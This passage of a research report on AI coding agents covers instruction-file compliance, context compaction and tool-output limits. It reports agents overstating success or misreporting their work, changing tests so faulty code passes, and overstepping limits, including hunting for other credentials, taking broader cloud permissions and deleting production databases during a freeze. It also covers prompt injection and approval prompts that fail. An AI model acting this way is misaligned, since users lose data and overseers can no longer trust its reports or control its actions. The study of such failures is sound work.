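Neither agent's results differed detectably between conditions (p = 1.00 for Claude Code and 0.66 for Codex), but the study could have missed even a large effect. Khatri calculates that a study with 17 tasks would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the tasks more times would help little, because most are either so easy that the agent always succeeds or so hard that it always fails. A gain like the 2.4 points in Gloaguen and colleagues' averages would be too small for this study to detect.

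Khatri's examination of the failures is more informative than the pass rates. In one task, the agent had to make a program renew its login token before the token expired. The agent instead made the program retry after a failure, and its code passed 109 tests and failed one. The project's general guidance would not have corrected this poor design choice. In 36 more runs of this task and another near miss, the AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a success. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest why an accurate file can still leave the score unchanged.

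The clearest change in behaviour was in one repository, opshin, a compiler whose AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the full AGENTS.md, and 1.67 times with the topic files, which had the same text as the full AGENTS.md in this repository. Average time fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 with the full AGENTS.md and 2,032 with the topic files.

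This result comes from only a handful of tasks and is not statistically significant. Khatri noticed it after the main analysis, and one of the four tasks with usable counts showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The result is still plausible, because the file contained a fact that the agent could otherwise learn only by waiting.

### Why the results differ

These findings are mostly compatible because Gloaguen and colleagues measured success and cost, while Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens. An agent could finish sooner with an instruction file and still solve the same number of tasks.

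The content of the files could explain some of the difference in effort. In a further test with GPT-5.2, Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from generated files. The average cost of a CTXBENCH task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. The agent was following the file both here and in opshin, doing more work because of the testing section and less because of the warning. For the web shop, "run `npm test` after every edit" would lengthen a session and "test only the file you changed" would shorten it.

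Cost and output tokens can also change in opposite directions. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, an average run used more than 300,000 input tokens and only about 5,000 output tokens. Providers charge different prices for the two, so a 20% drop in output does not lower the bill by 20%.

Khatri suggests another explanation, that the two earlier studies used different agents, but wrongly describes those in Gloaguen and colleagues' study as Claude-family. Only one of that study's four pairings used Claude, while two used Codex and one used Qwen Code. Khatri also suggests that Lulla and colleagues' savings come simply from adding text to the input, but longer input does not by itself reduce what the model writes.

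Some differences remain even among the Codex results. With instruction files written by developers, GPT-5.2 generated more reasoning tokens in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, while the closely related gpt-5.2-codex generated fewer output tokens in Lulla and colleagues'. Khatri found almost no change in time, tool calls or output with GPT-5.5. The three studies used different tasks, repositories and model versions, and none can show which of these matters most.

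### Which kinds of instruction help

Some sections of a file may add cost and others save it, so developers would benefit from knowing which to include. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) compared five kinds of content: a repository overview, descriptions of functions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the project. For each of five small Python libraries, models wrote a file for each of the 31 possible combinations. An agent then had to recreate the library from scratch using only that file.

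The model mattered far more than the content of the instruction file. With GPT-5.4, 13% of the rebuilt libraries passed all the original tests, while with Gemma 4, a smaller open model from Google, none did. GPT-5.4 did best when the file included rebuilding steps, with 13 of 80 libraries (16.25%) passing every test. Testing instructions came next, with 10 of 80 (12.5%). The gap is only three libraries, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

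Files with more kinds of content did not consistently produce better results, and the best results came from combinations of one to three kinds. Polandra and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding a library from a description is very different from fixing a bug in an existing project. In ordinary work the agent can read the code, which makes a description of each function less useful. In the removal tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, which are closer to normal use, taking out the overview, the tooling section or the testing section made no significant difference to success.

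### How reliably agents comply

The figures for uv show that a line in a file can have a large effect on average, but not that agents obey every line every time. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measures compliance in real projects. It compares explicit, observable instructions from files in 268 public repositories with 6,541 commits made by three widely used agents, using automatic checks created with the help of a language model. The study could evaluate 2,053 instructions, and mean compliance was 59.8%.

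Agents followed many instructions in every relevant commit and many others in none, so the 59.8% average is not the chance that an agent will obey any particular rule. Some of the instructions that were never followed may be out of date, and some of the automatic checks may be faulty. Agents might have done some of what the always-followed instructions required without being asked.

A before-and-after comparison partly addresses that problem. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found two projects that added a rule about four-space indentation after agents had begun contributing. The share of the agent's new lines that broke the rule fell from 61% to 11% in the project using Claude Code, and from 20% to 8% in the project using Copilot. These are large falls, though thousands of lines still broke the rule afterwards. The comparison covers only two projects, and other things may have changed in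 the meantime.

An agent can also follow a file too closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises an experiment in which an instruction file disagreed with the existing code. Codex rewrote the code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The test failures support the advice to prune outdated instructions.

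Instructions that the harness does not load have much less influence. In another study summarised there, by Yang, He and Zhou, agents worked in open-source projects that had separate rules for AI contributions. Without a reminder, they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Some agents also wrote "all tests pass" without having run a matching check. A team that wants an agent to know a rule should put it in a file that loads automatically and check the agent's claims of compliance.

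Agents can follow instruction files more reliably when software checks the rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. This works only for rules that software can test, such as those on indentation or forbidden commands. A program cannot easily judge whether a function is "small and focused".

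### File length, conflicts and long sessions

McMillan tested several common beliefs about how to lay out an instruction file. The study used 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, and one artificial rule, that every new or changed function begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never added the comment in 1,669 functions written without the rule, so any use of it was a response to the file.

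| What changed | Share of functions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Rule at the top, middle or bottom of a 250-line file | 67.7%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file, two files, or two files plus nested ones | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| No contradicting instruction, or one in another file | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence of no effect is strongest for length and the contradicting instruction, where a separate analysis favoured no effect over a substantial one. For position and number of files, the study could rule out only differences larger than about six percentage points.

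These results don't support the idea that the model will miss a rule because it is on line 250, or Anthropic's claim that models follow long files less reliably, at least for files of up to 500 lines. But McMillan measured only one very simple rule at a time, so the results can't show how compliance changes with the number of rules that apply at once. A long file with dozens of demanding rules might be harder to follow. The results also don't affect Anthropic's other reason for short files, which is that they take up less of the context window.

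The contradiction was also mild. The opposing instruction was a general request to keep comments out of function bodies, while the test rule asked for one specific comment and gave an auditing system as the reason. A model could easily treat the comment as an exception. In the web shop's conflict between `npm test` and `pytest tests/`, neither instruction can be treated as an exception to the other, so the result may not apply there.

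The task made a much larger difference than the layout. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. If that rate stayed constant, a 67% chance of following the rule would drop to about 53% after ten more functions.

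The real decline was less regular, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. On another, which asked for an analytics dashboard, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% for the last ten. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs an independent test. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) offers some support. It tests agents in coding sessions where the user makes several requests in turn, and reports that compliance drops quickly as the session gets longer. Unlike the losses from compaction, this decline can happen while the rule is still in the input.

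An agent that follows a style rule less consistently as a session goes on will leave some untidy code, but a single late violation of a rule such as "never push to main" could matter more than all the earlier compliance. None of these experiments tested whether agents follow rules like that, and a model may well follow a ban on a risky action more reliably than a request for a comment. Still, the results give no reason to expect perfect compliance from written instructions alone.

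The rates also vary between models. With the same file and tasks, 67.7% of the functions written by Sonnet 4.6 followed McMillan's rule, compared with 54.9% for Opus 4.6 and 82.0% for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 figure is not a fair comparison, because that model needed a later version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings. Opus 4.7 also differed from the other two in sometimes replying with a question instead of writing code. It did this in 18 of 100 runs with an instruction file and 20 of 50 without one, which suggests that a file may settle some of the questions an agent would otherwise ask.

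None of the experiments with published figures here tested the newer models now in use, so the exact rates may already be out of date. These models include Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which Zarzycki used for labelling in October 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

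## How command output shapes the next step

An instruction file gives the model guidance before the work starts. After that, most of the model's information about the task comes from the files it reads and the output of the commands it requests. The harness adds each result to the model's input, where it can influence every later step until it is removed.

### One turn in Codex

Bolin's January 2026 account of Codex shows how the input builds up item by item. The first input starts with OpenAI's own instructions, followed by the permissions message, the instruction files and then the user's request.

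In the web shop, that request is "fix the failing test". The model replies with a record of its reasoning and a tool call, which contains the command `npm test`, the folder to run it in and an ID. Codex runs the command and adds the output as a third item with the same ID, which links the result to the call. It then sends the whole list to the model again, with the three new items at the end.

Codex repeats this until the model returns a closing message, which ends the turn whether or not the task is finished. If the user replies, Codex adds the closing message and the reply to the list, and the next turn begins with everything from the previous one.

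Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), which analyses version 0.125.0 of Codex, most popular agents share this core design.

When the user changes the sandbox or approval setting during a session, Codex keeps the original permissions message in place and adds a new one, in the same format, at the end of the list. It also adds a new message when the folder changes. The model's input then contains both the old and new descriptions, and the model has to go by the later one. The harness enforces the new setting whether or not the model does this.

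### How the input grows

Codex resends the full conversation with every call. OpenAI's server could store it instead, but Bolin explains that self-contained requests are simpler and suit customers who do not allow OpenAI to keep their data.

The amount of text sent therefore rises much faster than the number of steps. Suppose the first model call sends *P* tokens and each step adds *d* tokens, counting both the tool call and its output. The second model call then sends *P* + *d* tokens, the third *P* + 2*d*, and so on. The total over *n* model calls is *nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2. The table uses illustrative figures of 10,000 tokens for *P* and 2,000 for *d*.

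| Model calls | Tokens sent in total | New tokens, if the cache always works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 28,000 |
| 20 | 580,000 | 48,000 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | 88,000 |

The last column shows the effect of prompt caching, which lets the provider reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the input. Doubling the number of calls more than triples the tokens sent but less than doubles the new tokens. The last column also gives the length of the final input, which has to fit in the context window. At this rate, a 200,000-token window would be full after about 95 calls.

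Caching works only if the new input begins with exactly the same text as the previous input. Changing the model or the list of tools partway through a session breaks the match. Rewriting the permissions message would also break it, so Codex adds a new message instead. An early version of Codex's support for outside tools listed them in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. If the cache failed completely at the eleventh call in the example, the provider would have to process all 30,000 input tokens instead of only the 2,000 new ones.

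### The share taken up by output

Microsoft says that built-in instructions and tool descriptions take up most of the input in short VS Code sessions, but tool results and messages dominate as a session grows. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source research agent. This figure comes from a preliminary test on 50 tasks and will differ for other agents. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan et al., 2026) also found that tool output was the largest part of the input in real sessions with newer models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models).

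The user sees little of what the model reads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* (May 2026 copy) describes a sample session that starts with a 45-token request. The model then reads four files, which add 6,900 tokens, and later runs the tests, which add 1,200. The terminal shows only one line for each file and the number of tests that passed. Even a user who watches the whole session can't easily tell whether the output was complete or whether the model understood it.

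### Limits on a single result

One command can print more text than the context window holds, so harnesses limit how much of it the model receives. In Codex, the user can set how many tokens to store from each tool result. OpenAI's sample configuration from September 2026 uses 12,000.

Claude Code shortens the output of successful and failed commands differently. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, also from September 2026, the model receives up to about 30,000 characters from a successful command. If the output is longer, the harness saves it to a file and gives the model the file's location and a short preview from the start of the output. For a failed command, the limit is about 10,000 characters. If the output is longer, the model receives only the beginning and the end, without a file containing the rest.

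A failing test run therefore gets the smaller allowance, although its details may matter most. If the shop had several hundred tests, the report on the delivery test could fall in the middle of the output and be cut. The model might receive the opening lines and a closing count of one failure, but not the line with "Tuesday". It could then guess at the cause, or run that test alone to get a short, complete result.

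As of December 2026, Anthropic lets users raise `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH` from 30,000 to 150,000 characters, but this changes only how much text Claude Code reads back from its working file. The model still receives an excerpt of the same size. A different setting, `bashOutputMaxChars`, raises the amount the model receives from a successful command.

Having a subagent read long output also keeps that output out of the main session. In Anthropic's sample session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The main session never receives the files, so any mistake in the subagent's result can carry over into the rest of the work.

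### Clearing old results

A harness can also remove output that the model has already used. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature for developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. It clears the oldest tool results first when the input passes a set size. Anthropic says that the record of each call stays, so the model can still tell that it ran a command and can run it again if necessary. Rerunning the command works well for a file that is still on disk, but less well for an intermittent test failure or the output of a one-off database change, because a second run may give a different result.

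Lindenbauer and colleagues tested how removing old output affects agents' performance. They ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, in three setups. In the first, the agent kept its full history. In the second, the harness hid all tool output from before the last ten turns. In the third, a model replaced older turns with a summary. The table shows the percentage of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

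| Model | Full history | Old output hidden | Older turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

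For most of the models, hiding old output halved the cost with little effect on success. This suggests that output is useful mainly in the few steps after it arrives. In the last row of the table, both methods reduced success by a statistically significant amount, although Lindenbauer and colleagues say that neither did. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Clearing also has a drawback that the success rates do not measure: it changes text near the beginning of the input, so the provider can no longer reuse its computation for anything after the change. *CoACT* (2026) avoids this by shortening each new result before it enters the input and leaving earlier text unchanged. Shortening is also risky, because output mixes ordinary text with exact values such as file paths and checksums. He et al. found that ordinary text tolerates heavy compression, but changing one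 character in an exact value can make a later action fail.

### What compaction keeps

When the input approaches its limit despite these measures, the harness compacts the whole session. Codex originally did this only when the user typed `/compact`. The model wrote a summary, which became the new input. By January 2026, Codex was compacting automatically, using an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items. Bolin says one of these items preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, but it is encrypted, so users cannot check what it has kept.

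*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of agents' source code, found that Codex can compact the conversation before a user's turn or during one. In both cases, it puts the session's initial context back into the input. Gemini CLI was the only agent in the study that checked its own summary.

In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, and unfinished tasks. It drops full command outputs and the model's intermediate reasoning. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026 the harness then rereads up to five of the files that the model had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model receives only its location. If a single output is so large that the context window refills right after each summary, Claude Code stops summarizing after a few attempts and shows an error.

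Compaction seems to do little harm to the task, at least with recent models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested this on long tasks in OpenCode, an open-source harness, triggering compaction at sizes from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning research, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The experiment used only three research papers, with two runs for each setting.

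The choice of summariser also affected some models' scores. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's barely changed. Saving the entire old history to a file that the agent could consult did not beat an ordinary summary.

### Instructions lost in the summary

Compaction preserves the user's rules less well than the task. In ProgramBench, another of the tests, an agent must rebuild a program and may not copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the old program in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth compaction, even though the harness's prompt explicitly required the summary to keep constraints. Results varied widely by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Opus 4.6 leaving out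 0.51.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. They used one language model to list the 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and another to check whether the summaries kept them. The summaries omitted 19% of the instructions overall. They omitted 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent should do or touch.

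Their explanation is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the limits for that. The project's files also preserve some kinds of information better than others. In the shop's code, the edited `delivery.js` shows that the function should count calendar days, but nothing shows that the developer said to leave the payment system alone.

A refusal at an approval prompt probably has the same weakness, since it reaches the model only through the session history. Suppose the developer refuses to let the model install the date library, and the model starts writing its own date function. After compaction, the summary may mention the unfinished function but omit the refusal, so the model tries to install the library again. With Codex's default settings, the developer would have to refuse a second time. A saved permission rule would still apply,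 because the harness stores it outside the conversation.

It is harder to show that losing a rule causes an agent to break it. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so missing rules cannot explain why they began. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested this directly and found that models stayed within the user's limits when the summary kept them, but often broke them when the summary left them out.

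Users can keep lasting rules in the project's main CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reloads after compaction. They can also control what the summary keeps by adding a "Compact Instructions" section to that file or typing a command such as `/compact focus on the API changes`. A larger context window delays compaction and makes it less frequent, so there are fewer chances to lose a rule.

### Correcting mistakes from output

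Command output lets an agent find and fix its own mistakes, as when the shop's second test run revealed the missing library.

Command output can also correct a mistake in the agent's own report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. When the user questioned the number, the agent listed the folder, which it could have done before reporting, counted ten files and corrected its record.

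An agent can correct its own error only if the output reveals it, and some failures produce no such output. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would exist. The routine it relied on skipped every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

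The harness can contribute to these silent failures. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, so an environment variable the model sets in one command is gone by the next. On Linux, users can limit the memory available to commands. If a command exceeds the limit, the operating system stops it, but the result doesn't mention the limit. The model may then look for a bug in the program when the memory limit is the cause.

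A command can also appear to fail when nothing has gone wrong. Programs return a number called an exit code when they finish, and zero usually means success, but some return 1 for an ordinary result such as "no matches". Claude Code recognises this for common search and comparison commands, including `grep` and `diff`, but treats an exit code of 1 as a failure for others, such as `pgrep`, which searches for running programs.

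Claude Code is more explicit about timeouts. Commands have two minutes to run by default, and the model can request up to ten. When the time runs out, the harness usually moves the command to the background and returns a message that it has not finished. Without that message, the model could easily treat a half-finished test run as complete.

### Reports that go beyond the evidence

At the end of a turn, the model writes a summary of its work, and many users rely on it. Yang and colleagues compared 435 of these summaries from SWE-chat with the records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%).

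To see what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers studied 339 other claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims had more than one problem, so the shares for each type of problem add up to more than 100%.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after a push to the wrong repository |
| Misreported number, action or check result | 13.3% | "All clean", based on one line of a checker's output |
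| Unproven or incorrect technical explanation | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, reported as the cause |
| Real work or results credited to the wrong place or version | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the healthy version was the old one |

Plain misreading of a check was fairly rare, at 6.2% of the claims. The "All clean" report was one example. The agent had run Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files had been checked and that no fixes had been applied. A later run found a formatting error that the filtered-out lines could have shown.

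More often, the output was genuine but proved less than the agent claimed. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user it would not hang, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests, but those tests could not show whether the changes had reached the right repository.

The shares in the table come from problems that users noticed, and users may notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong explanation. The 37% figure does not have this bias, because Yang and colleagues drew those reports at random. It still depends on their judgement of how much evidence a claim needs.

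*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) shows that a correct verdict can also hide faulty reasoning. In one experiment, all 122 of the agents' verdicts were correct, but sixteen responses misreported facts and another eleven went beyond the permitted scope. A test that scored only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

An agent's report of failure may be more reliable than its report of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In four cases, agents said that code worked or that they had verified it, although it had never run in its final form. This can easily happen when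 an agent edits the code after its last test.

Outright cheating seems to be less common than these overstatements. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen combinations of models and harnesses on small tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, though Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. This is compatible with the much higher figure from SWE-chat, since real sessions are longer and Yang and colleagues counted all unsupported claims, even innocent ones.

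When users challenged a bad report, the follow-up took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of agent work, not counting the time users spent reading and replying. The average was 12.7 minutes, which suggests that follow-ups of fifteen minutes or more were not unusual.

Software can catch many of these claims by comparing the report with the session's records. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of common problems. It found 87% of the unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model to look for them. About 91% of the claims it flagged were actually unsupported. In one false alarm, it flagged a report that `npm install` had created a file because no later command had confirmed that the file was there. The installation had succeeded, and it normally creates that file.

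## The accidents and attacks that approval is meant to prevent

Approval prompts are meant to stop an agent from taking actions that are hard to undo. A deleted database may be gone for good, and a stranger who gets a password can use it until someone changes it. A false report is much easier to fix, because the user can ask the agent for a correction.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, going beyond what the user authorised in order to help with the task. It may make an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, for example by treating a shared branch as its own. It may follow instructions that someone else has planted, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own.

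Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an overeager agent got a login error partway through a task and, without asking for help, began searching configuration files and environment variables for other credentials that might work. Those credentials could have been meant for a different job.

In another case from the log, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic does not assign this case a cause, but it fits the description of an honest mistake. Honest mistakes are easily confused with overeagerness, since Anthropic classes as overeager another agent that deleted branches on a shared server after misinterpreting an instruction.

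Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds three cases from inside the company in which a model reviewer stopped the agent's actions. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account. In the third, the agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Overeager actions like these are hard to catch because the agent is working on the user's problem, so its reasoning contains nothing hostile.

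Overeager actions and honest mistakes clearly happen in ordinary use. Prompt injection also appears in public reports, although many of those come from security researchers showing that an attack is possible. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it had not seen misaligned models in practice, though it tested every model for misalignment before release.

Anthropic has also published figures on serious harm that users had not requested. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, assessing how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database (the live database that customers depend on), compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Because these figures cover only flagged sessions,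 the share of all sessions is presumably much lower.

### What 290 public reports describe

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security faults. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action.

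Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers studied 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions.

Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. When overwriting files, agents replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files and replaced real data with invented data. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets.

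Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Users could recover easily in 31% of cases, often through Git, and recovery took considerable work in the remaining 29%. Where the agent's reaction was known, in 68% of cases it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, in 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account.

The next table shows the causes that Zhong and colleagues identified across all 290 reports. One report can have several causes, so the numbers overlap.

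| Where the failure lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any model failure | 168 |
| | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness | Any harness failure | 218 |
| | Protection that failed or did not apply | 147 |
| | Fixed rules that did not suit the task | 130 |
| User review | Any review failure | 105 |
| | Actions auto-approved | 80 |
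| | Uninformative approval prompt | 31 |

In 50 of the 130 wrong actions, the agent understood the task but did too much. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. These cases are close to what Anthropic calls overeager. Another 27 were technical slips that look like honest mistakes, such as a misplaced quotation mark that made a command wipe an entire drive.

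The largest group, 76 reports in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, is harder to match to Anthropic's causes. Some agents deleted files that the user had wanted to archive, which could be a misunderstanding. Others changed the tests so that faulty code would pass. Those agents arguably put a goal of their own (passing the tests) ahead of the user's, though this is very different from deliberately pursuing an unrelated aim.

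Of the 56 reports about unfollowed instructions, 38 involved an instruction that the model ignored. In 28, compaction had removed the instruction from the input. A better model might solve the first problem, but it still couldn't follow an instruction missing from its input.

More reports describe harness failures than model failures. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its built-in file tools, but a shell command could still reach the same files. In 52, a filter checked the wording of commands and missed what they would do. Fixed rules allowed damage when they were too loose and led people to turn protection off when they were too strict. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

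### Where user review failed

Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). The most common problem, found in 80 reports, was that actions were approved automatically, so nobody reviewed them. In some cases this was because users did not want to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

In 31 reports, a prompt gave the user too little information to decide. Approval prompts usually show a command, and the user has to work out its effect. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex was asked to replace one word in one file and requested approval for a dense shell script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched the result. Short commands can be just as hard to assess. A prompt to run a project's setup script, or `npm test` in the web shop, looks routine, but a user who approves it accepts whatever the underlying script contains.

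At least six reports must involve both problems, because the two counts add up to 111. For example, a user might approve an unclear command once and choose not to be asked about similar ones again.

### What complaints cannot show

A collection of complaints cannot show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm. It can't rank the products either, because the number of reports about each one also depends on how many people use it and where they post their complaints. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. GitHub issues make up 71% of the collection, so products whose users report bugs there are probably overrepresented.

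People are also more likely to report losses they notice, such as a wiped drive, than losses that may leave no visible trace, such as a leaked key. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the affected user remained unaware. The collection therefore probably contains too few losses that users didn't notice.

Automatic approval appears in 28% of the 80 reports. The reports alone are weak evidence about risk, because judging whether skipping prompts is dangerous also requires knowing how much ordinary work runs without them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts. If the same were true of all 13 harnesses throughout the study period, automatic approval would be barely more common in the reports than in ordinary use. This comparison is rough, since the products, dates and definitions differ, and some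 people may skip prompts only where they have little to lose.

The study also leaves out accidents that review prevented, because nobody files a report when a user refuses a dangerous command. The 105 cases show ways in which review can fail, but there is no count of prevented accidents to compare them with.

As a remedy, the researchers built YoloFS, an experimental file system that relies less on asking in advance. It sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, and asks beforehand only about sensitive access, because reading a secret can't be undone. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it and interrupted the user less.

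YoloFS protects files on the user's machine. It could not have restored the databases in the next two cases, because both belonged to outside services.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

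The deletion happened even though the project was under a "code and action freeze" and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) mentions a further instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

According to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*, the agent could reach the live data because Replit apps used a single database for both development and live data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) likewise attributes the accident to a configuration that let the agent write to production during a development task.

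Nobody approved the deletion. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when database queries came back empty. The first claim fits the other evidence, but panic is a poor explanation, because a model asked to explain its behaviour will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what led to the action. The agent also wrote that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin then restored it.

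Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its restore feature, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan without changing the code. Replit's 2026 documentation describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot change the database itself, so a freeze on live data no longer depends on the model following an instruction.

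### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent destroyed the company's production database within nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by a company called Railway.

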